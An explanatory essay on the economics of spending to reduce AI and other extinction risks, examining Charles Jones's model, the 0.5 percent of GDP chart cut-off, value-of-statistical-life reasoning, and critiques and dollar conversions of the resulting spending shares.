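# Should spending to prevent human extinction be a fixed share of GDP? The 0.5 percent benchmark and what it implies

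## The question and where the 0.5 percent figure comes from

Governments pay to reduce the risk of death through road safety rules, pollution limits and vaccination programmes, and economists have standard methods for valuing this protection. Over the past two decades, a few writers have applied these methods to the risk that an event such as an engineered pandemic or the misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills everyone. Their estimates tend to be large enough that it makes sense to state them as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. How large should that percentage be, and should a government adopt one at all?

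One figure in circulation, 0.5 percent of GDP, dates to a March 2025 paper by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* includes a chart headed "When is optimal spending ≥ 0.5% of GDP?", which shows the combinations of assumptions for which the best level of spending in his model is at least that high. The combinations that fall outside mostly pair a low risk of extinction with spending that does little to reduce it.

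Jones uses 0.5 percent as a cut-off for drawing a chart. He does not propose it as a budget, and he gives no particular reason for choosing it over a nearby number. In a footnote, he adds that a cut-off of zero would produce an almost identical chart, because the best level of spending rises very steeply once the assumptions favour spending at all. His simulations support this. He ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions, and the best amount was nothing in 33.1 percent of runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of runs fell in between, so the model hardly ever yields 0.5 percent. Jones's main claim is that in most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

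### What the terms mean

A GDP share is yearly spending divided by the economy's yearly output. Mitigation spending is the resources used to lower extinction risk, including output that people give up as well as money that governments pay out, so its share of GDP is not the same as a share of the government's budget. In his opening example, Jones estimates that the United States "spent" about 4 percent of GDP on limiting deaths from Covid-19, in the sense that people cut back their economic activity and the country produced that much less, though no legislature voted for that sum. Similarly, if a country slowed down a dangerous technology and grew more slowly as a result, the lost growth would be mitigation spending.

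Extinction risk is the probability that an event kills all humans within a stated period. Jones's central assumption is a one-time risk of 1 percent over roughly the next decade. Reading it as 1 percent a year would distort the results that depend on it.

Existential risk includes extinction, but also outcomes in which people survive and civilisation collapses for good, or humanity permanently loses its prospects in some other way. Jones uses the wider term in his title, but the only catastrophe in his model kills everybody. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked about catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment from automation or the concentration of economic and political power. He also asked whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of all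 individuals. One reason to doubt this is that extinction also prevents later generations from existing, and Jones's central case leaves them out. Lashkari's questions suggest that the model covers only part of what people fear from AI, though they don't establish how much the missing part is worth.

The optimal share is the share of GDP beyond which another dollar of mitigation buys safety that people value less than the consumption it displaces. Saying that the optimal share is "at least 0.5 percent" sets a floor. If the true optimum were 8 percent, spending 0.5 percent would be better than spending nothing but still far too little. The "0.5 percent threshold" refers to the set of assumptions under which Jones's model gives an optimal share of at least 0.5 percent.

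### Three questions that run together

Even if an amount is worth spending, it does not follow that governments should spend that percentage of GDP every year. The two claims involve three separate questions, and Jones's paper addresses only one of them.

How much is worth spending now depends on how large the risk is, how much of it money can remove, how soon the danger arrives and how highly people value their remaining years of life. The answer could just as well be a dollar amount as a share of GDP.

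Whether to set the amount as a share of output is a question of policy design. Jones reports shares partly for convenience, because he chooses units that make initial output equal to one, so every amount in the model is a fraction of output. A government that accepted his estimate could still budget a fixed sum, or fund projects in order of merit until the next one failed a cost-benefit test. A share has practical advantages, since it grows with the economy and allows comparison between countries of different sizes, but these are unrelated to the value of avoiding extinction.

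The model is least useful for deciding whether the share should stay fixed. It has a single period of danger, ten years long in the central case, and the catastrophe either happens at the end of that period or never does. People spend on mitigation during the period and afterwards consume everything they produce, so mitigation spending drops to zero. Jones accordingly writes of spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year "over the next decade". Justifying a permanent 0.5 percent requires a further argument, for example that the danger will last or that new dangers will keep replacing old ones.

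### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea that ordinary safety economics supports heavy spending against extinction is about twenty years old. Jones credits it to Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and Jason Matheny's article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). Both reason from the value people place on their lives and conclude that societies should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such risks.

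Two later books, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), instead emphasize people who do not exist yet. There could be trillions of them, and whether they ever exist depends on how present generations handle nuclear, biological and AI technologies. This is the case from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously to what we should do today.

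In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley object that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far because it implies that humanity should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if this requires extreme sacrifice from everyone now alive. They say a democratic government cannot base its policy on that. They argue instead that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments undertake. On this view, a finance ministry can decide to pay for, say, pandemic preparedness by applying the rules it already uses for other hazards, without taking a position on the moral status of future people.

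Jones reached a similar position using a different method. In 2020 he and two other economists, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, estimated that society would pay 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the deaths from Covid-19, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. Then, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones calculated how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. The result depends heavily on assumptions about how much people gain from extra income when they are already rich. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the acceptable risk as 33 percent if each proportional rise in income keeps adding the same amount to wellbeing, and as 2 percent or less if the gains fade faster. If AI also halves death rates from disease, the acceptable risk rises to about 25 percent even in a case where the gains fade fast.

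In the 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He writes that the question at first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", and that the pandemic changed his mind. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so comparable spending might be worthwhile. But the pandemic was short, as he concedes, and there is little reason to think that the 4 percent of GDP was the right amount. He instead bases the model on the value of a statistical life, a measure of what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, which US agencies put at about $10 million.

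### How the claim has travelled

In the abstract of a January 2025 draft of the paper, Jones wrote that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was "optimal" in most of the scenarios he considered. By March he had softened this to say that such spending "can be justified", and he kept that wording in the version for his chapter in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

Jones left the chart with the 0.5 percent cut-off out of a talk in July 2025 and put it back in August. The closest thing to a modest spending proposal in this material is on the last August slide, where Jones calls it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, which is below the 0.5 percent figure.

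Other people's summaries have mostly given higher figures. An October 2025 forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), gave Jones's conclusion as 1 to 8 percent of GDP a year. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, so 3 OOMs is a factor of a thousand.) The 8 percent is roughly the average across Jones's simulations, not an upper limit, and the range leaves out the third of runs in which he found that the best amount to spend was zero. The post's dollar figures also don't match its percentages. It gives the range as $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but if 1 percent of GDP is $290 billion, 8 percent is about $2.3 trillion.

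The New York Times brought the argument to general readers in November 2025 with *An Economist Asked, How Much Should We Spend to Avoid the A.I. Apocalypse?* (2025). Two months later, Stanford's business school published an interview with Jones by Dave Gilson (2026), who reports that optimal spending "should be at least 1%" of US GDP. In the paper, that claim holds only for most scenarios. Gilson also reports that about a third of the scenarios called for no spending, either because the risk was negligible or because the money would achieve nothing. Jones said in the interview that he could not tell what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

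In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers retold the argument in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. He begins with airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, and applies the same reasoning to AI. He also discloses that Jones is on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, from July 2026, lists Jones among several academics who have taken leave to join AI companies. According to Wolfers, Jones wrote both papers behind the essay, one on the growth bargain and one on mitigation spending, before the move. He was therefore not an Anthropic employee when he wrote them, but a reader may reasonably keep the employer in mind when judging what he has said about AI since. Jones also co-leads an advisory group on productivity and jobs for the US central bank, according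 to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

### The figure in dollars

Gilson puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which implies a GDP of about $31 trillion. Half a percent is about $155 billion. The shares in Jones's paper and slides come to the following amounts on the same basis.

| Share of US GDP | Its place in Jones's work | Dollars a year |
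|---|---|---|
| One third of 1 percent | Amount he calls straightforward to justify | About $100 billion |
| 0.5 percent | Cut-off for the chart | About $155 billion |
| 1 percent | Level that is justified in most scenarios | About $310 billion |
| 8.1 percent | Average optimal share across the simulations | About $2.5 trillion |
| 15.8 percent | Optimal share under his central assumptions | About $4.9 trillion |

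The economy has grown since Gilson wrote. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, before adjustment for inflation. The unadjusted rate is the right one for converting a share of GDP into current dollars. BEA (2026) had estimated 8.0 percent for the second quarter. Applying those two quarters of growth to a starting point of $31 trillion gives a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, and 0.5 percent of that is about $160 billion a year. This is approximate because it starts from Gilson's rounded figure and leaves out any growth in the first quarter. These amounts are for the United States alone, although the spending is meant to reduce a risk to everyone.

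## How a small risk of death becomes a share of GDP

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and that each would pay $100 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the measure on which Jones builds his model. It reflects what people would pay to remove a small risk, not a price they have put on a certain death, their own or anyone else's.

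A researcher quoted in Econsalut's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020) makes the same calculation with 10,000 people who each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, for a total of $10 million per expected death avoided. She treats the $1,000 as the fundamental measure and the $10 million as a convenience. The distinction is easy to forget because anyone can multiply $10 million by a risk of any size, even one for which nobody has observed what people pay.

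Economists estimate how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death by surveying them or observing their choices. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the examples of people buying bike helmets and smoke alarms, and of workers earning extra to service nuclear reactors. US agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies mainly on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The $10 million that Jones uses is therefore within the official range, though slightly below the main figure.

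Platypus Economics applies the VSL to airbags, which cost $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life saved. At a VSL of $10 million, those lives are worth $50 billion, about eight times the cost. Spread across 340 million Americans, the cost is about $18 per person a year, and it reduces each person's annual risk of death by roughly 1 in 68,000. The total is about 0.02 percent of GDP. That figure comes from dividing the cost of a worthwhile safety device by the size of the economy, not from anyone choosing a percentage.

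### From $10 million to several percent of income

Jones applies the same price to a 1 percent risk of extinction. One percent of $10 million is $100,000 per person, and American GDP per person is about $85,000 a year. People would give up more than a year's output to remove the risk because doing so protects all their remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over twenty years, the payment is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person. Over ten years, it is about 12 percent. Jones rounds this to between 5 and 10 percent of income a year.

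These percentages are the most it would be worth paying to remove the entire risk. If spending could remove only half of the risk, the maximum would fall by half, and if spending could not reduce the risk at all, the right amount would be zero. Jones makes this point too, and he arrives at his more cautious claim about 1 percent of GDP only after accounting for how effective the spending would be.

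### The comparison with Covid-19

Percentages this large invite disbelief, and this is where the pandemic serves Jones as a precedent: the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP over a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. (The 1.3 million American deaths he cites are closer to 0.4 percent of a population of 340 million.)

But the 0.3 percent counts people who died despite the precautions. The benefit of the lost output was the deaths it prevented, and estimating those requires guessing what the virus would have done otherwise. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam of the University of Chicago, whose work ProMarket describes, used a simulation from Imperial College to estimate that social distancing could save 1.7 million American lives. They valued this at $7.9 trillion, over a third of GDP in 2019, which would far exceed a 4 percent loss. By contrast, *The Benefits of Coronavirus Suppression*,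 which assesses the American restrictions of spring 2020, puts the net benefits of suppression policies as probably positive and possibly substantial, but perhaps close to zero. So the pandemic is decent evidence that a rich country can bear a loss of several percent of output for a short time, though, as Jones concedes, it does little to show that 4 percent was the right amount.

Age complicates the comparison in the other direction. Greenstone and Nigam gave each age group its own VSL, and their total works out to about $4.5 million per life, less than half of Jones's figure. Econsalut lists three common ways to handle age: one value for everybody, a constant value for each remaining year of life, or a value that peaks in middle age. The choice matters a lot for a disease that mostly kills old people. Extinction would kill people of all ages, so an average value fits it better, and a 0.3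 percent chance of extinction would take away more expected years of life than Covid did at the same death rate.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked how much people should have been willing to give up, which avoids relying on what they happened to lose. The basic formula in Hall and colleagues is

α ≈ δ × v × LE

where α is the fraction of one year's consumption that society would surrender, δ is the added mortality, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and LE is average remaining life expectancy. Their answer was the 28 percent mentioned earlier for mortality of 0.44 percent, and 41 percent for mortality of 0.81 percent. Jones's 2025 paper calls the 28 percent a share of GDP, but the original is a share of consumption, which is smaller. Using his figure of $56,000 for consumption per person, it comes to about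 18 percent of GDP. That is still more than four times what the country lost.

The same formula reproduces the $100,000. If $10 million is spread over 40 remaining years of life, each year is valued at $250,000, or about 4.5 years of consumption. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 0.01 × 4.5 × 40 = 1.8 years of consumption, or about $100,000.

### What 0.5 percent would have to achieve

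The same calculation can show how much risk a fixed amount of spending must remove to be worthwhile. Half a percent of U.S. GDP per person, which is $85,000, is about $430 a year, or $4,300 over ten years. Dividing $4,300 by the $10 million value of a statistical life gives 0.043 percent. The benefits would exceed the cost if ten years of spending lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.95 percent.

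The break-even reduction changes a little with the assumptions. Jones values a 40-year-old's life at $7.5 million when the danger is ten years off, because the person will then have only 30 of their 40 remaining years left. At that value, the break-even reduction is about 0.06 points. If GDP is $31 trillion, the cost rises to about $460 per person a year, and the lower break-even rises from 0.043 to 0.046 points. Discounting costs and benefits at 7 percent a year, the highest rate in US guidance, raises the two break-evens to about 0.06 and 0.08 points. Jones calls spending a third of 1 percent of GDP straightforward to justify, and that amount needs a reduction of only about 0.03 points to break even.

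A cut of 0.04 percentage points is more demanding when the initial risk is smaller. The programme has to remove about one twenty-third of a 1 percent risk, but more than two-fifths of a 0.1 percent risk. If the risk starts below 0.04 percent, no programme can pass, even by eliminating it.

Some forecasters put the risk that low. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions) gave a 0.03 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2050, while AI specialists gave 1.1 percent. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a forum post using the tournament's results, values removing one hundredth of the superforecasters' AI extinction risk at $3.4 billion to the United States, with a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 3 percent. The author warns that the workings are unchecked, but this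 figure is easy to reproduce. At that rate, removing the whole risk would be worth about $340 billion, while spending 0.5 percent of GDP for ten years would cost roughly $1.55 trillion. On the specialists' forecast, it would be worth more than $12 trillion, and a programme that removed an eighth of the risk would break even.

Passing the test shows that a programme is better than doing nothing, but not that it is the right size, because the test compares total cost with total benefit. Suppose spending 0.5 percent of GDP lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, but the first fifth of the money achieves the whole reduction. The programme passes, yet the government could save about $124 billion a year and be just as safe. Now suppose each dollar removes as much risk as the one before it, up to 3 percent of GDP. Spending 0.5 percent passes again, but is far too little. To tell these cases apart,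 the government needs to know how much risk the last dollar removes.

### A package with a price

Shulman and Thornley go further than most writers on this subject by applying the test to a list of actual measures. Most of the list concerns pandemics: prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a "Nucleic Acid Observatory" that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The list also includes steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that the package would cost $319.6 billion over ten years and round this up to "less than $400 billion".

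They count as a catastrophe any event that kills at least 5 billion people, including many that humanity would survive. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of at least 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. They assume the package would lower the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths as much, or about 0.055 points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

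The table shows how much the result depends on the inputs by comparing each benefit with the rounded cost of $400 billion. The benefit in the $50,000 row is half the benefit in the $100,000 row, and the other benefits come from Shulman and Thornley. A quality-adjusted life-year is a year of life weighted for health.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million a life, 7% discount rate, risk falls by 0.1 points | $646 billion | 1.6 |
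| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, 7%, 0.1 points | $412 billion | 1.0 |
| $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, 7%, 0.1 points | $206 billion | 0.5 |
| $11.8 million a life, 3%, risk falls by 0.5 points | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Researchers often cite the $50,000 figure as a threshold for funding medical treatments in the United States. The package as a whole fails that test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the threshold has no particular moral standing and that nobody has updated it for inflation or income growth since the mid-1990s, which seems fair. They also believe that many of the individual measures would still pass.

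The most uncertain input is the reduction in risk. The two philosophers defend the 0.1 points by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Both numbers are judgements, and on their cautious assumptions the package costs more than it is worth if the reduction is below about 0.06 points. The pandemic measures have firmer support, because preventing ordinary pandemics is enough to justify them. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than those measures cost.

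Spending $400 billion over a decade comes to $40 billion a year, or about 0.13 percent of current US GDP, which is roughly a quarter of the 0.5 percent benchmark. Of that, Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, or about 0.003 percent of GDP a year. Their paper supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general, but it does not directly support spending 0.5 percent of GDP on AI.

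Some parts of the package may not be worth buying, even if the whole is. A package that returns $1.60 per dollar can include measures that return only 50 cents, and some measures make others less useful. In one of their examples, safer research and the observatory would each cut a 1 percent risk in half if adopted alone, but once one is in place, adding the other cuts the risk by only 0.25 percentage points. The spending is also harder to justify for smaller countries, since one with a fifth of America's population would save about a fifth as many of its own citizens for the same money.

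### Can the price stretch this far?

Economists usually measure the VSL on risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year. Jones multiplies the result by a risk a hundred times larger. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid the small risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the large one, and almost nobody could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Each further dollar given up also hurts more, because less income is left. The estimates in Hall and colleagues fit this pattern, since mortality rises by 84 percent between their two cases but the amount people would give up rises by only 46 percent.

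Jones partly addresses this by spreading the payment over a decade and by using a full model in which each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. This is one reason his central estimate is 15.8 percent of GDP, while a rough version of the same calculation gives 40 percent.

The objection has much less force against 0.5 percent. To break even, spending $430 a year would have to reduce risk by about 0.043 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 23,000 a year. People already weigh risks and payments of that size when they buy safety equipment or take a dangerous job. Someone could reject the $100,000 figure as meaningless and still accept the break-even calculation for 0.5 percent.

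The remaining problem is that the chance of AI causing extinction is "subjective and uncertain", as Chevalier (2025) puts it in *Existential AI risk*, whereas a worker on a dangerous site has some idea of how often people there get hurt. Chevalier asks how the public could judge whether policymakers are spending enough on the AI risk. Official VSLs come from risks with a track record, so they don't show how people would treat a probability that experts cannot agree on.

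### Is extinction the sum of individual deaths?

In a published response to Jones, the economist Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but she questions how much. Neither Covid-19 nor the usual applications of the VSL involve the end of humanity, so Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person. She notes that this assumption has precedent but may not match what societies will pay.

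Americans might pay less per life to prevent extinction than to reduce other risks of death. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad apart from the deaths involved, and Chevalier raises the possibility that the public sees it as less bad than the sum of those deaths. US spending on asteroid defence implies a value per life far below the official one, though she also suggests that people may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The benefits are also shared more widely. A person who stayed at home in 2020 protected themselves first, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, but money that prevents extinction protects everyone on Earth equally. What Americans pay to save some American lives may therefore be a bad guide to what they would pay to prevent extinction. However, the break-even calculation above counts only American lives, so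 it assumes only that Americans would pay for their own protection even if other countries contributed nothing.

There are also reasons to think the sum is too low. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, since death from cancer tends to be more unpleasant, and Shulman and Thornley suggest doing the same for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. They also cite a survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The proportion rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted respondents to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today. Because the answers depend so heavily on framing, they are weak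 evidence for any particular price, but they do suggest that many people, on reflection, see a loss in extinction beyond the deaths themselves.

For the 0.5 percent figure, the break-even reduction in risk doubles to about 0.09 points if extinction is half as bad as the sum of the deaths, and falls to about 0.02 if it is twice as bad. The 37-fold gap between the superforecasters and the specialists matters much more than this dispute. Changing how extinction is valued could close a gap that wide only if people who do not yet exist were given substantial weight.

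### Adding one generation

Jones leaves future people out of his central case, then considers a version in which society cares about one future generation, equal in number to everyone alive now. A typical American in his model is about 40 and has perhaps half a life left, so Jones values a newborn's life twice as much. The new generation is therefore worth twice as much as the current one, and including it triples the total value at stake. The break-even reduction in risk for spending 0.5 percent of GDP falls to about 0.014 percentage points at $10 million a life.

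When the stakes triple, Jones's optimal share less than doubles, from 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent of GDP. The first 15.8 percent already removes much of the risk that money can remove, and each extra dollar comes out of a smaller amount of consumption. He considers the tripling conservative because future people may be richer and live longer than we do.

But one generation is an arbitrary place to stop. Counting ten generations on the same terms would multiply the value at stake by 21 and lower the break-even to about 0.002 points. Shulman and Thornley want governments to count future people only as far as living citizens are willing to pay on their behalf. They point out that US regulators have already counted this kind of moral concern, for example what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In their illustration, each American is willing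 to give $5 a year. That would raise $1.65 billion, or about 0.005 percent of GDP, for projects such as refuges that would mainly benefit people not yet born.

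## The model behind the 0.5 percent threshold

Jones modeled how much safety each additional dollar buys in order to find the right amount to spend, not only whether a given amount is worth spending. The 0.5 percent threshold comes from the model's central equation.

### A choice between consumption and safety

In the model, one representative person stands in for everybody. This person receives an income y over the period of danger, which lasts T years, and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation spending, x. The probability of extinction at the end of the period is δ(x). People enjoy their consumption during the period either way, and if they survive, they go on to a future worth V. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

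u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consumption, and the discount factor β makes future wellbeing count slightly less than present wellbeing. Income may grow quickly because of AI, but mitigation does not slow that growth.

The model uses one person to represent everyone, so everyone pays the same share at the same time and nobody can free ride. Chevalier notes that Jones does not specify who would do the spending. She suggests reading the model as a set of national governments, each spending on its citizens' behalf in proportion to its GDP.

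The wellbeing function is u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Jones uses θ = 2, which gives u(c) = ū − 1/c and means that someone who cuts consumption by 10 percent values an extra dollar about 23 percent more. The constant ū represents the value of being alive. Without it, wellbeing would be negative at every level of consumption, and death would count as an improvement.

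### How spending lowers the risk

Everything specific to extinction is in the risk function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx)

If nobody spends anything, the risk is δ0. A fraction φ of it is mitigable, and the rest, (1 − φ)δ0, remains no matter how much people spend. If each of N people spends x, total spending is Nx, and α measures how strongly that spending reduces the mitigable part.

Since α is hard to picture, Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that would disappear if the world spent one full year of GDP on the problem. The equation is αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). Suppose that ξ is one half, the total risk is 1 percent, and half of that is mitigable. One year of GDP then lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a second year of GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and the risk never falls below 0.5 percent. Jones assumes that each dollar spent on safety removes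 a little less risk than the one before it, so the first dollar is always the most effective.

### The rule for the best amount

At the best level of spending, the following condition holds:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing that people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Lashkari expresses the condition using the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth $10 million, people should keep paying until another dollar from each of them lowers the probability of extinction by only one in 10 million.

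Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to use with rough numbers:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, so the left side is the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption. η is the elasticity of risk, the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in spending. δ is the risk that remains after the spending. The value of life is what people's remaining years are worth to them, discounted to the present and stated as a multiple of one year's consumption.

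He then uses values he considers low for the elasticity (0.01), the risk (1 percent) and the value of life (180). Their product is 1.8 percent, so it could be right to spend about that share of GDP. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent, but he returned to the original values in his August slides.

The two pairs have the same product, but the full model gives a different best share for each. If the risk is 0.1 percent and the other assumptions keep their central values, the best share is zero. The shortcut fails to capture this because the elasticity depends on how much people already spend, and it falls to zero as spending does. At zero spending, both sides of the rearranged formula equal zero whatever the other numbers are, so the formula cannot show whether the first dollar is worth spending. Answering that requires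 the condition from which the formula was derived.

### Solving the central case

Jones chooses a central value for each assumption, and for five of them also chooses a range to use in simulations. The ranges are based largely on judgement.

| Assumption | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without mitigation, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Mitigable share of risk, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
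| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Curvature of wellbeing, θ | 2 | Fixed |
| Discount factor, β | 0.99 per year | Fixed |
| Value of future generations | 0 | Fixed |

The 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person. It falls by a quarter because the danger is ten years away, as in the $7.5 million figure. Discounting at 1 percent a year then cuts the remainder by roughly a tenth, to about 122.

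With initial income and population both set to one, x and s are the same number. Putting the risk function into the condition for the best amount then gives

e^(αNs) = P × (1 − s)²

where P = αN × φδ0 × discounted value of life. The letter P is not in the paper, but it collects terms that are. It measures how much consumption people would trade for the safety that the first dollar buys. In the central case, αN is 6.93, the mitigable risk φδ0 is 0.005 and the discounted value of life is 122, so P is about 4.23. The first dollar buys safety worth $4.23. (This takes the units as Jones sets them, although the value of life is in years of consumption and the period lasts ten years, a mismatch that needs its own check.)

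As spending rises, each additional dollar removes less risk and reduces wellbeing more. The two sides of the equation are equal when s is 15.8 percent. Spending that share for ten years takes 1.58 years' worth of GDP and removes two-thirds of the mitigable risk, so the chance of extinction falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Lashkari writes the result as 0.16 times $86,000 per person, or nearly $14,000.

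The rearranged formula can be used to check this level of spending. The elasticity is 0.275, the remaining risk is 0.67 percent, and the value of life is about 103 because each dollar is worth more to people who consume less. These multiply to 0.19, which is also the ratio of the 15.8 percent spent to the 84.2 percent left over.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Jones next varies the assumptions one by one, leaving the others at their central values.

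| Case | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains | Mitigable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Mitigable share 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Mitigable share 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| Effectiveness 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| Effectiveness 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
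| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

Halving the risk or halving the value of life gives the same budget, 8.3 percent, because the equation uses only their product. Someone who thinks official agencies overvalue life by a factor of two will therefore support the same spending as someone who accepts the official value but thinks the risk is half a percent.

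The best share is highest when spending is moderately effective. If a year of GDP removes only 20 percent of the mitigable risk, the best share falls to 7.2 percent because the money buys little safety. If it removes 80 percent, the share falls to 12.5 percent because a smaller sum is enough to remove most of that risk. Solving the equation for other values of ξ shows that the share peaks at about 15.9 percent when ξ is near 0.47, close to the central value of 0.5. Someone much more optimistic or much more pessimistic than Jones about what safety spending can do would therefore spend less than he does.

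Similarly, if the danger is 20 years away rather than 10, people spend a smaller share of GDP each year but more in total, about two years' worth of GDP instead of 1.6.

Jones describes the case behind the highest figure, 29.5 percent, as equivalent to tripling the value at stake, but an exact tripling gives 27.4 percent in his equation. The published number comes out if living people have ten fewer years left when the danger arrives and the newborn generation keeps its full value. The stakes are then about 3.7 times as high as in the central case.

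Jones stresses that every one of these variations gives a best share above 5 percent. This is only partly reassuring, because each variation starts from a case in which the first dollar returns more than four times its cost. Changing two assumptions together can lower the share much further. Halving both the risk, to 0.5 percent, and the portion of it that is mitigable, to a quarter, cuts the best share from 15.8 percent to about 0.6 percent. Halving the value of life as well cuts it to zero.

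### Ten million combinations

The simulations are meant to deal with this problem by varying five assumptions at once, with every value in each range equally likely. Jones repeated them with one future generation included, and again with the initial risk anywhere between 0 and 10 percent.

| | Central ranges | One future generation counts | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
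| Median best share | 6.4% | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| Runs with zero spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

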